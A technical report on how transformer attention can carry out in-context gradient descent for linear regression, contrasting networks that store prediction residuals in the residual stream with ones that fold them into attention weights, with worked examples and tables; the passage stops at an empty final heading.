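# Explicit residual terms in in-context gradient descent by attention

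## Regression from examples in a prompt, and the question of the error

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to carry out a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few French words and their English translations can translate the next French word. In-context regression is a much cleaner case, in which the network predicts a number from other numbers. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and labels, then one more input without a label, and the network estimates the missing label.

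Theorists like the regression case because they can say exactly what a network might be computing. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that one layer of attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer's input, can reproduce one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent fits a model in small steps, each driven by the error, which is the gap between a label and the model's current prediction of it. A network can match the predictions of gradient descent without computing this error, because other arithmetic gives the same predictions. Its outputs alone therefore don't show whether it computes the error.

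### The task

The usual form of the task comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* For each prompt, they drew a random weight vector w and random inputs, computed each input's label as its inner product with w, and listed the input-label pairs followed by a new input. Training adjusts the network's weights over a very large number of such prompts. The network's weights are then frozen, and each test prompt has its own w.

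Garg and colleagues' network, a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters, took 20-dimensional inputs and performed nearly as well as least squares, the fit with the smallest total squared error and the best possible estimator for this problem. Least squares recovers the function exactly from 20 examples, while the transformer had a normalised squared error of 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the network was trained on 32 million weight vectors and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of them would give an error of around 0.2 on a new prompt. The network must therefore fit the function during the forward pass, the single run from input to output.

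That leaves open which fitting procedure the network uses, and gradient descent is only one candidate. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared a 16-layer transformer with several textbook methods on noiseless problems in eight dimensions, and its predictions were much closer to ordinary least squares than to a single step of gradient descent. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, explains that gradient descent is studied so often because attention multiplies and adds, and gradient descent on a linear model needs nothing else. Least squares in closed form also needs a division, or a matrix inverse in several dimensions. Hagiwara built a two-layer network for one input variable that divides using layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each token's vector by its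 own spread, and gave an example of a trained network that uses this construction.

A similar set-up is used in practice. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) predicts a missing column of a table by in-context learning, using up to a million rows in one forward pass. As in the theory, rows with known answers include an embedding of the answer, and the rows to be predicted lack this embedding and attend to the rows that have it. The algebra below does not transfer directly, because the model does not use the simplified attention that the theory assumes.

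### Tokens, the label slot and the stream

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors called tokens, and a regression problem can be turned into tokens in more than one way. Akyürek and colleagues gave each input and each label its own token, padded with zeros. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly put each pair (x, y) in a single token, which spares the network some work. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Its first layer had become highly sensitive to the neighbouring token before its performance jumped to that level. They took this as evidence that the first layer copies each label next to its input, leaving one layer for the fitting.

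With joined tokens, the query input u is missing its label, so by convention a zero takes the label's place and the query token is (u, 0). The label slot is the coordinate that initially holds an example's label or, in the query token, this zero.

Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector a token carries at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that each layer writes to and any later layer can read. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that people who build transformers by hand usually have each layer write only to empty coordinates. But a layer can also add to the label slot, and if it subtracts a prediction from the label there,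 the slot then holds the error.

The word "residual" has two unrelated meanings. In statistics, a residual is a label minus the model's prediction for that input. The neural network sense goes back to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), in which a block of layers learns the difference F(x) = H(x) − x between the desired mapping H and the block's input x, and x is then added back. Both senses can appear within a few lines, as in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025), which describes residual errors inside the residual stream. Here, *residual* always means the prediction residual, and *stream* means the network's running sum.

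Treating the label slot as a single coordinate, as in a hand-built network, is an idealisation. In a trained network the slot is more likely to be a direction in a larger vector space, because a stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Bordelon and colleagues accordingly describe the slot by a vector along which the network writes the labels in and reads the prediction out, with the inputs in directions at right angles to it.

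### Linear attention

In an attention layer, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Every token has a query vector, not only the one called the query token. The inner product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. A standard transformer uses the softmax function to convert each token's scores into positive weights that sum to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

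*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that some efficient transformers use linear attention, but it is popular in theoretical work because its algebra is simple. The output is a plain sum of products, so one can write down what several layers do in a row and compare it term by term with a known procedure. However, linear attention differs from the softmax attention in most transformers that people use. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax layer with one attention head (one set of the three matrices), it could not match a step of gradient descent. With two heads, whose unwanted terms nearly cancelled, the layer came much closer but still had trouble reaching the same loss. Results about linear attention therefore apply only approximately to standard attention.

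Most of these models also need a mask, a rule that keeps the query token from contributing to what the other tokens receive. Without it, the query's placeholder zero would count as a label. This has no effect on a single step from zero weights, because a zero label adds nothing to the sum. From the second step on, however, the network would also fit the point (u, 0), which is not among the examples.

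### Gradient descent from zero weights

Take N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model that predicts w·x for the input x. The residual of example i is

rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ

and the loss is the squared residuals, summed and divided by 2N. Its gradient with respect to w is −(1/N) Σ rᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent moves w against the gradient by a learning rate η, so with the step size s = η/N each step is

w ← w + s Σ rᵢxᵢ

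Each gradient step multiplies each residual by its input, adds up the products, and moves the weights by s times the total. This changes the predictions, so the residuals need recomputing. If the weights start at w = 0, every prediction is zero and the initial residuals are the labels.

The weights can be removed from this altogether. Taking the inner product of both sides with the query input u gives a rule for the query's prediction f, and doing the same with each example's input gives a rule for the residuals:

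f ← f + s Σ rⱼ(xⱼ·u)

rᵢ ← rᵢ − s Σ rⱼ(xⱼ·xᵢ)

These two rules perform the same gradient descent, but they update one number per token, and each update is a sum of numbers weighted by inner products of inputs. This clearly resembles linear attention, and *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) uses the prediction form to make that connection. Sign conventions differ between papers. Von Oswald and colleagues and the time-series paper subtract the label from the prediction, while this report follows Bordelon and colleagues in subtracting the prediction from the label.

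### Two steps by hand

As an example, suppose the prompt contains three (x, y) pairs, (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query input is 3, and s is 0.1. The joined tokens are then (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0).

At the start the weight is 0 and the residuals are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying each residual by its input and adding the results gives 1×1 + 2×1 + 4×2 = 11. A tenth of that is added to the weight, which becomes 1.1. The model now predicts 1.1, 1.1 and 2.2 for the three examples, so the residuals are −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8. The same sum is now −0.1 + 0.9 + 3.6 = 4.4, so the weight rises by 0.44 to 1.54. The prediction for the query is always three times the weight.

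| | Weight | Residuals of the three examples | Prediction for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 0 |
| After one step | 1.1 | −0.1, 0.9, 1.8 | 3.3 |
| After two steps | 1.54 | −0.54, 0.46, 0.92 | 4.62 |
| Least squares | 1.833 | −0.833, 0.167, 0.333 | 5.5 |

The squares of the inputs add up to 6, so each step multiplies the distance to the least-squares weight by 1 − 0.1×6 = 0.4. That distance goes from 1.833 to 0.733 to 0.293. (With s = 1/6, a single step would reach the least-squares weight exactly, so the example uses a smaller value.) The residuals do not all go to zero, even at the end, because the first two examples have the same input but different labels, so no line can fit both. The query never has a residual because its label is unknown, so only its prediction builds up.

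### Where the error could be

Suppose a two-layer network receives this prompt and outputs 4.62. Two steps of gradient descent give the same number, and the second step in the hand calculation used the residuals −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8. Does the network represent these residuals, and does any part of it use them?

A test for explicit residuals has to use the second row of the table. The starting residuals equal the labels 1, 2 and 4, which any network receives in the prompt, so finding them in the network is not evidence that it computes residuals. After the first step the residuals differ from the labels; in the first example, the label is 1 and the residual is slightly negative. A network that performs only one step never needs these new residuals, so the test requires at least two steps.

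There are four answers in play:

- The error is stored: the first layer changes the examples' label slots from 1, 2 and 4 to −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8, and the second layer reads the new values (an explicit solution).
- The error is folded into the attention weights: the labels stay as they were, and the network gets 4.62 directly as 0.42×1 + 0.42×2 + 0.84×4 (a folded solution).
- The error is computed in passing, as in *Transformers with Signatures* (2026), where the attention score between a token carrying the current coefficients and a token carrying an example equals that example's residual, and only the updated coefficients stay in the stream (a transient residual).
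- The error belongs only to the analyst's description: gradient descent predicts what the network outputs, and −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 occur in the analyst's derivation and in none of the network's own steps.

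## The view that the error is written into the stream

A network can store the residuals as a by-product of making its prediction. In Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, one layer of linear attention subtracts a prediction from the label slot of every token. The query's slot starts at zero and ends up holding the negated prediction, while each example's slot starts with its label and ends up holding the residual, the label minus the prediction. A network of this kind would need extra machinery to compute the prediction without also computing the residuals.

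That is the best argument that in-context gradient descent involves a stored error. The argument does not depend on how the network got its weights, although von Oswald and colleagues also found that small trained networks end up close to their construction.

### One head, one gradient step

Take the joined tokens (x, y), with a zero in the query's label slot, and let gradient descent start from zero weights. Proposition 1 then needs very little from each matrix:

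- The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the label, so the score between tokens i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ.
- The value matrix deletes the input and keeps the label with its sign reversed, so token i's value is (0, −yᵢ).
- A projection at the end multiplies the result by the step size s.

Let aⱼ stand for whatever token j's label slot currently holds. The layer leaves the inputs alone and changes the slots by

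aⱼ ← aⱼ − s Σ aᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the examples only. This holds for every token j, including the query token. For an example, where a starts as the label, it is the update rule for residuals in gradient descent. For the query, where a starts as zero, it is the update rule for the prediction f with the sign reversed. So a single attention head covers both rules, and the tokens differ only in their starting values.

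The minus sign is necessary because the examples' slots need to hold the label minus the prediction. With a plus sign, the query slot would hold the prediction directly, but the examples' slots would hold the label plus the prediction, which the next layer can't use. All tokens share the head, so the query's prediction comes out negated, and the network has to multiply it by −1 at the end. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that transformers usually have a final projection that can do this.

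They also note that the matrices are not unique. Only two products matter, the value matrix combined with the projection and the key matrix combined with the query matrix, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the layer's output unchanged. The constant can be negative, so a layer could have positive labels as its values and negative scores and still subtract the same prediction from the same slots. The sign and size of a value vector alone therefore mean little when looking for this solution in a trained network, and it is better to look at what the layer adds to the stream.

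Zero starting weights matter here too, because with any others the value matrix would have to subtract a prediction from the label before the first gradient step.

### Why the layers can be stacked

A second layer with the same matrices takes a second step of gradient descent. This is a little surprising, because the construction computes a step from zero weights, and after the first step the weights should no longer be zero.

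Von Oswald and colleagues explain this view by rewriting the loss. Suppose a gradient step changes the weights from w to w + Δw. The error on an example is then (w + Δw)·x − y, which equals w·x − (y − Δw·x). The loss is therefore the same whether one adds Δw to the weights or subtracts Δw·x from the labels. The attention layer changes the labels, and the weights of the imagined linear model stay at zero throughout.

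The induction is short. Let w_k be the weights that ordinary gradient descent reaches after k steps from zero, and suppose that after k layers each example's slot holds yᵢ − w_k·xᵢ and the query's slot holds −w_k·u. The next layer subtracts s Σ aᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) from slot j, which one can regroup as

(s Σ aᵢxᵢ)·xⱼ

When the aᵢ are the residuals, the bracket is the step gradient descent takes from w_k to w_{k+1}. So the example slots become yⱼ − w_{k+1}·xⱼ and the query slot becomes −w_{k+1}·u. At k = 0, w_0 is zero, so the example slots hold the labels and the query slot holds zero, as required.

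The construction represents the weight vector w_k only through its effect on each token's own input, which is one number per token. No token contains w_k itself, which has d components for d-dimensional inputs. The residuals are therefore the only record in the example tokens of how far the fitting has progressed.

### The example, layer by layer

With the prompt from the hand calculation and s = 0.1, two layers change the label slots as follows.

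| | Example (1, 1) | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) | Query (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer one | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −3.3 |
| After layer two | −0.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | −4.62 |

Layer one subtracts 1.1 times each token's input from its slot, and layer two subtracts 0.44 times the input. These multipliers are the two weight changes from the hand calculation. Reversing the sign of the final value in the query's slot gives the prediction, 4.62.

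The second row is the strongest evidence for a stored error, because layer two reads its values, −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8, and they are true residuals. The first row is not evidence of one, because it holds only the raw labels that layer one reads. No layer reads the last row, −0.54, 0.46 and 0.92, because the output comes from the query's slot and there is no third layer to attend to the examples.

A network of this kind with K layers writes K new sets of residuals and uses K − 1 of them, so the residuals that a one-layer network writes have no effect on its prediction.

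### Why an example's slot holds a residual

The induction above assumed the exact matrices of Proposition 1. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023) proved a more general result under much weaker assumptions in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, as a step toward showing that transformers can fit non-linear functions. They consider attention in which the weight between two tokens can be any suitable function of their inputs, such as the plain inner product, softmax or ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero).

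Their identity concerns any example i, at any depth:

slot of example i = yᵢ + what the query's slot would hold if the query's input were xᵢ

To prove it, suppose the query's input is xᵢ. The query token and example token i then have the same input, and their label slots differ by yᵢ. The vector an attention layer adds to a token depends only on the examples and the token's own input, which are the same for both tokens, so the first layer adds the same vector to each. Their inputs remain equal and their label slots still differ by yᵢ, so the same argument applies to every later layer. The query contributes nothing to the examples, so replacing its input with xᵢ does not change any of them.

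Because the network's prediction is minus the query's slot, the identity means that each example's slot holds its residual under the network's current predictions.

The table shows this. A query with input 1 would hold −1.1 after layer one and −1.54 after layer two. The first example, with label 1, holds 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 after layer one and 1 − 1.54 = −0.54 after layer two. The first two examples have the same input and labels that differ by 1, so their slots differ by 1 in every row.

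The proof does not use gradient descent. It holds for any value matrix, and it still holds when the layers change the inputs as well as the slots, because tokens with equal inputs undergo equal changes. It therefore covers GD++, von Oswald and colleagues' name for a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also transforms the inputs to correct for the curvature of the loss. GD++ described their deeper trained networks better than plain gradient descent did. Under GD++, the slots hold the residuals of GD++'s predictions, which differ from the residuals in the table.

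Cheng and colleagues needed the identity for a further proof. Their network performs gradient descent on a function f directly, where von Oswald and colleagues' network does so on a weight vector, and each step adds

r Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(·, xᵢ)

to the current f. Here K is a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, and r is a step size. The attention layer supplies K through its scores, and by the identity the slots supply yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Without the identity the layer would only be adding up unexplained numbers from the stream.

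Layer one overwrites the examples' labels with residuals, so any later layer that reads from the label slots is using an error. The original labels are gone unless the network keeps a copy in another direction of the stream. This family of networks therefore stores the error by default.

The identity is also weaker than it may look. It holds even for a network with random weights, where the slots contain the errors of worthless predictions. It determines what the slots contain, but not whether the contents help. It also does not settle whether "error" is the best word for a quantity measured on an example that the network has just used for fitting.

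### Where the identity fails

The proof needs two tokens with the same input to receive the same update, and some common designs break this.

One way to break the identity is to let the query vectors read the label slot. Suppose the score between two tokens is the product of their inputs plus the product of their label slots. For the first example, (1, 1), the scores with the three examples become 2, 3 and 6, and the layer subtracts 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×3 + 4×6) = 3.2 from its slot, which leaves −2.2. A query token with input 1 has a zero in its slot, so its scores are still 1, 1 and 2, and its slot would hold −1.1. Under the identity, the first example's slot should then hold 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. Cheng and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that neither keys nor queries read the label slot. They note that earlier work assumed the same and that the best possible one-layer linear transformers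 satisfy the assumption. It is stronger than the identity requires, because keys can read the slot without breaking the identity. A key belongs to the sending token and affects all receivers alike. A feed-forward layer that reads the slot does break the identity, as a query vector does.

The causal mask used in many transformers can also break it, because each token then receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the first token receives only its own label and ends up with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The second receives two labels and ends up with 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The third receives all three and ends up with 1.8, as before. These are still labels minus predictions, but the predictions come from different models, with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1. The query's slot after layer one is still −3.3, from the weight 1.1. Layer two then gives a prediction of 5.16, where gradient descent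 gives 4.62, though 5.16 happens to be closer to the least-squares answer of 5.5. So a probe trained to find the residuals of the shared model would be wrong for most tokens, even though each slot holds an error from some model.

With no mask at all, the network also fits the query's point (3, 0) from layer two on, which causes a subtler problem. The slots after layer two are 0.45, 1.45, 2.9 and −1.65, all consistent with a single weight of 0.55. Within this prompt, each example's slot therefore does hold its label minus the prediction of a shared model. But that model now depends on the query, so the slot is no longer the error of a function determined by the examples alone.

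A mask can treat the two kinds of token differently, and the identity still holds with one sign changed. Bordelon and colleagues subtract the updates for labelled examples and add them for the points to be predicted. The examples then hold y − f and the other tokens hold f, so an example's slot is its label minus what the query's slot would hold, and no sign needs reversing at the end. Bordelon and colleagues note that one could equally use the same sign everywhere and negate the output.

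### A theory built on the residual slot

Bordelon and colleagues use this arrangement as the basis of a theory of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its depth, width, training time or context length grows. They assume, rather than derive, that labels and inputs occupy separate directions of the stream and that the value matrix maps the label direction to itself and ignores the inputs. These assumptions are essentially the choices in Proposition 1, so their model is not independent evidence that transformers store residuals. It does show how much of a network's behaviour follows if they do.

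Under these assumptions the examples form a closed system. Their residuals in one layer depend only on their residuals in the layer before, and the points to be predicted have no influence. Let r be the list of residuals, y the list of labels, and G the table of inner products between the inputs of the examples. In the simplest case the residuals after ℓ layers are

r = (I − sG)^ℓ y

where I is the identity matrix. In the full model a matrix Γ, which training determines, sits inside the inner products and makes the steps longer in some input directions than in others, and s is one divided by the product of the number of layers and the number of examples.

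The prediction is then a running total, to which each layer adds s Σ rᵢ(xᵢ·u), using the residuals it receives. In the worked example, the two layers add 3.3 and 1.32. Depth matters because each extra layer shrinks the residuals further. Without noise in the labels, the error left in the weights after L layers contains a matrix raised to the power L, and Bordelon and colleagues use this to derive the part of the loss that falls as depth grows.

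The right-hand side of the formula for r contains only the inputs and the original labels. So although the network computes the residuals step by step and stores them, each residual is also a fixed combination of labels, which a network might form in some other way.

### An error with coordinates of its own

Akyürek and colleagues store the error much more openly. Their Theorem 1 says that a transformer can take a gradient step on one example using a fixed number of layers, and that the size of the stream need only grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. The proof is a list of elementary operations, each of which takes one transformer layer and writes its result into coordinates of its own:

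1. Copy the input x into the token that holds its label.
2. Compute the prediction w·x.
3. Subtract the label to get w·x − y.
4. Multiply this error by x.
5. Write the current weights w into the stream.
6. Subtract a multiple of w from the product in step 4, which gives the gradient with weight decay (a penalty on large weights).
7. Update the weights.
8. Copy the new weights to the token that holds the next input.
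9. Multiply the new weights by that input to get its prediction.

The prediction, the error, and the product of error and input therefore each have their own coordinates, and the original label remains. The error is prediction minus label, so it has the opposite sign to a residual as defined here. The error coordinate contains an error only in the token that holds a label. Step 3 runs on every token, and in tokens that hold inputs the label coordinate is zero, so the error coordinate contains the prediction w·x.

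Linear attention multiplies residuals by inner products of inputs, but here the network has to multiply two numbers within one token. Akyürek and colleagues do this with the feed-forward part of the layer. Its activation function, GeLU, is curved near zero, so for small a and b the difference GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is approximately a constant times ab.

In the theorem, the network processes one example per step, so the errors it stores differ from those in the table. Suppose the weights start at zero, there is no decay, and each update subtracts 0.1 times the error (prediction minus label) times the input. After the example (1, 1), the weight is 0.1. The example (1, 2) then has a prediction of 0.1 and an error of −1.9, and the weight becomes 0.29. The example (2, 4) has a prediction of 0.58 and an error of −3.42, and the weight becomes 0.974. The prediction for the query is about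 2.92, compared with 3.3 after one step on all the examples together. The errors −1, −1.9 and −3.42 are computed at three different weights, and the network doesn't need to recompute the earlier ones because each is used only for its own weight update.

One pass through the prompt this way takes a number of layers proportional to the number of examples, while Proposition 1 needs one layer for a step on the whole set. Von Oswald and colleagues mention this difference and say it is unclear whether training would ever find weights like those in Akyürek and colleagues' construction. That construction is still the clearest case of a stored error, because the network writes the error, keeps it apart from the label, and reads it in the next layer. The network also stores the weight vector w, which von Oswald and colleagues' network never does. This makes the error less central, because the stored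 weights already record the state of the fitting, so the scratch coordinates can be reused for the next example.

### Temporal-difference errors in the same slot

Constructions from reinforcement learning offer a check on all this, because the error there has a different form. An agent moves through a series of states and collects rewards. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with each later reward discounted by a further factor γ. One way to estimate values from a recorded series of states is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for a state by an amount proportional to

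reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state) − (estimated value of the current state)

This is the temporal-difference error. It compares one estimate with another estimate plus a single observed reward, rather than with an observed answer as a residual does, because nobody observes the true value of a state.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a linear-attention network that performs one step of this procedure per layer. Each example token holds the features φ of a state, γ times the features φ′ of the next state, and the reward, which takes the place of the label in regression. The query token holds the features of the state whose value the network should estimate, and zeros elsewhere.

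The change from Proposition 1 is in the scores. The sending token contributes its φ, and the receiving token contributes γφ′ − φ. As before, let aᵢ be the contents of the slots. The sum s Σ aᵢφᵢ is the change in the weights, Δw, and token j's slot changes by

γΔw·φ′ⱼ − Δw·φⱼ

These changes add up over several layers, so an example's slot holds the reward plus γw·φ′ minus w·φ, which is the temporal-difference error for the current weights. The query has zeros in place of φ′, so its slot holds −w·φ, the negative of the estimated value. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for the query's slot, and the same algebra gives the result for the examples.

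A small example shows what is new about the slot. Let the state features be single numbers, with γ = 0.9 and s = 0.1. Suppose the agent goes from a state with feature 1 to a state with feature 2 and gets a reward of 1, then goes back and gets a reward of 2. Layer one uses the rewards to move the weight to 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) = 0.5. The slots change from 1 and 2 to 1.4 and 1.45. The first error grows because the network now estimates the next state's value at 1.0 and the current state's at 0.5, and 1 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. Cheng and colleagues' identity also holds here if φ and γφ′ together count as the token's input.

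The same slot works for other learning rules. Wang and colleagues get the residual gradient method by letting the sending token contribute φ − γφ′, and TD(λ), which also gives credit to earlier states, by changing the mask. In both cases the receiving token's part of the score stays the same, so the examples' slots still hold temporal-difference errors, and the next layer just uses them differently.

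With a single layer, a simpler version also works. The receiving token contributes only −φ, and the slots hold the reward minus w·φ, which is not a temporal-difference error. The prediction is still correct because the weights start at zero and no second layer reads the slots. Wang and colleagues found that training led to this simpler version in one-layer networks and to the full version in networks of two to four layers, as one would expect if the contents of the slots mattered only when a later layer uses them.

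Later constructions in this line of work do not keep the error in the slot, starting with the average-reward version in Wang and colleagues' own paper. Each token in that version has an extra memory coordinate, which in the examples holds the difference between the estimated values of two successive states. The reward row is unchanged. One head sends the reward minus the average so far, another sends the memory, and the layer adds their outputs, so the error exists only in the sum.

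The two constructions from 2026 differ further. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, use ordinary softmax attention. In the 2024 design, one head can subtract one prediction from another because the linear score for γφ′ − φ is the difference of two scores, but softmax weights do not separate this way. Xie and colleagues therefore give each token one coordinate for the estimated value of its current state and another for the discounted value of the next, and leave the reward unchanged. In every layer, the value matrix computes the error as the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value, and the layer uses it to update both estimates. The stream therefore stores the quantities needed to compute the error, and each layer recomputes it from them.

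In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, the examples never change. At each step, the network appends a token that holds the current weight vector. The attention score between this token and an example equals the example's temporal-difference error, and the value vector is the example's features times a learning rate. The products of the two, summed over the examples, give the change in the weights. The appended tokens have zeros for features, so they add nothing to the sum and the network needs no mask. As in *Transformers with Signatures*, attention computes the error while updating the weights, and no token stores it.

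## The view that the error is folded into the attention weights

In Bordelon and colleagues' formula, (I − sG)^ℓ y, each residual is a weighted sum of the original labels y, with weights that come only from the inner products of the inputs in G. The prediction adds up residuals, so it is also a weighted sum of the labels. A network could compute the weights from the inputs first and apply them to the labels once, at the end. It would make the same predictions as gradient descent but would never contain the residuals.

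### Moving the brackets

Let g be the list of inner products between the query input u and the example inputs, so that gᵢ = xᵢ·u. After m steps of gradient descent, the next step adds s Σ rᵢgᵢ to the prediction. With the formula for the residuals put in, this contribution is

s g·(I − sG)^m y

One can evaluate the product from either end. The explicit network starts from the right, repeatedly multiplying the labels by I − sG to get a new set of residuals each time, and uses g last. Starting from the left, one repeatedly multiplies g by I − sG, which is allowed because G is symmetric, and uses the labels last. Both orders give the same number, but only the first produces residuals as intermediate results.

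Adding up the contributions of k steps gives the effective label weights

a = s [I + (I − sG) + … + (I − sG)^(k−1)] g

and the prediction is Σ aᵢyᵢ. Each aᵢ is also the amount by which the prediction rises if label i rises by 1 and nothing else changes.

In the worked example, g is (3, 3, 6), so the first step has weights 0.1g = (0.3, 0.3, 0.6). For the second step, Gg is (18, 18, 36), so the extra weights are 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12 for the first two labels and 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the third. With labels 1, 2 and 4, these extra weights add 1.32 to the prediction. The second layer of the explicit network also adds 1.32, which it computes from the residuals −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8.

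| | Weights on the labels 1, 2 and 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Two steps | 0.42, 0.42, 0.84 | 4.62 |
| Three steps | 0.468, 0.468, 0.936 | 5.148 |
| Least squares | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 5.5 |

The first example's residual turns negative after one step, but the weight on its label keeps growing. The correction that the residuals make in the explicit network appears here as slower growth in that weight, which increases by 0.3 in the first step and 0.12 in the second.

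The weights also have a form that suits attention. Let C be the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, which has one row and one column per input dimension. Then aᵢ = xᵢ·q, where

q = s [I + (I − sC) + … + (I − sC)^(k−1)] u

Taking k steps of gradient descent amounts to replacing the query input u with another vector q of the same dimension. In the example, C is 6 and q is 0.42 after two steps. Attention scores are also inner products, so a single attention layer can apply all the weights at once if q is already available.

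### One layer as kernel smoothing

With a single step, there is no error to fold into the attention weights, because the prediction s Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·u) is a sum of raw labels weighted by the similarity between each input and the query. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method from the 1960s that estimates the value at a point from the labels of other points, weighted by a kernel. If a feed-forward layer first turns each input x into m(x), the kernel becomes m(xᵢ)·m(u). Softmax attention is also a form of kernel smoothing, and it is closer to the classical method because its weights are positive and sum to one, while the linear weights in the example sum to 1.2.

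Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that this weighted sum is the best that one layer can do. They studied a single head of linear attention with inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. The weights that minimise the average training loss give the prediction η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·u) for a particular constant η. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer puts a fixed matrix inside the inner product, which changes the kernel. The prediction keeps the same form even when the labels come from a non-linear function, such as a random neural network.

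Mahankali and colleagues correctly describe this layer as one step of gradient descent. Their layer has no skip connection, so it returns the weighted sum without adding it to the token. An example token therefore outputs a prediction based on the examples before it, and no label slot ever holds a label minus a prediction. For one layer, gradient descent and kernel smoothing are the same arithmetic, and the only "errors" the layer uses are the labels themselves.

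Von Oswald and colleagues consider the smoothing view limited and say it comes from looking at a single attention layer. In a deeper network, each layer can transform the labels again, so the network can take several gradient steps and reduce a squared error, which smoothing does not do.

They are right about smoothing with a fixed kernel, where the weight on a label depends only on that example's input and the query. Removing the third example, (2, 4), from the prompt leaves the weight on the first label at 0.3 after one step, but raises it from 0.42 to 0.54 after two steps. A fixed kernel cannot produce that change. But the reply does not refute the folded view, which lets each weight depend on all the inputs. The second layer has to compute something more, and the result can change either the labels or the weights.

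### A folded network with two layers

The formula for q leads directly to a network that takes two gradient steps without changing the labels. This network is derived here, not taken from a published construction or a trained network.

For two steps, q = 2su − s²Cu, which is 0.2u − 0.01Cu in the example. A layer of linear attention can compute Cu because it equals Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·u), a sum of the inputs weighted by their inner products with u. The tokens are the same as before, plus a spare slot that is as wide as the input and starts at zero.

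- In layer one, the queries and keys read the inputs, and the values carry the inputs where Proposition 1 has the labels. The query token receives 1×3 + 1×3 + 2×6 = 18 in its spare slot.
- In layer two, the query token's query vector is 0.2 times its input minus 0.01 times its spare slot, or 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42. The keys are the raw inputs, so the scores are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.84. The values are the raw labels, and the output is 0.42×1 + 0.42×2 + 0.84×4 = 4.62.

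The network does not use the labels until its last operation. Its prediction equals that of two gradient steps for any examples and any query, in any number of dimensions.

It makes the same error without a mask. The query token then also attends to itself in layer one, which adds 3×9 = 27 to its spare slot. The slot holds 45, the query vector shrinks to 0.15, and the output is 1.65, the same as the explicit network's prediction without a mask.

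The extra machinery that a network needs to avoid computing the residuals turns out to be d more numbers per token, for d-dimensional inputs.

### Residuals that no layer reads

Attention heads act on every token, so the folded network also computes the two-step model's predictions for the examples. Layer one puts 6, 6 and 12 in the examples' spare slots. Their query vectors in layer two are then 0.14, 0.14 and 0.28, and the layer computes predictions of 1.54, 1.54 and 3.08.

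The final contents of the example tokens depend on where the last head writes. If it follows Proposition 1 and subtracts its output from the label slot, with a sign change at the end of the network, the label slots of the two networks compare as follows.

| | Example (1, 1) | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) | Query (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, after layer one | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −3.3 |
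| Folded, after layer one | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both, after layer two | −0.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | −4.62 |

After layer two, the two networks have identical slots. The folded network has written true residuals into its stream, but only after the last layer that could have read them. Finding residuals at the end of a network is therefore no evidence that it used any. Cheng and colleagues' identity already implies this, because it covers both networks. It even holds for the folded network after layer one, where the query's slot is zero and each example's slot holds its label minus zero.

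The last head could also write to a new slot and keep the labels, so that each example token would hold both its label and its prediction. The network never subtracts one from the other, but a probe could, so distinguishing the two networks requires checking what layer two reads.

### More steps, and a causal mask

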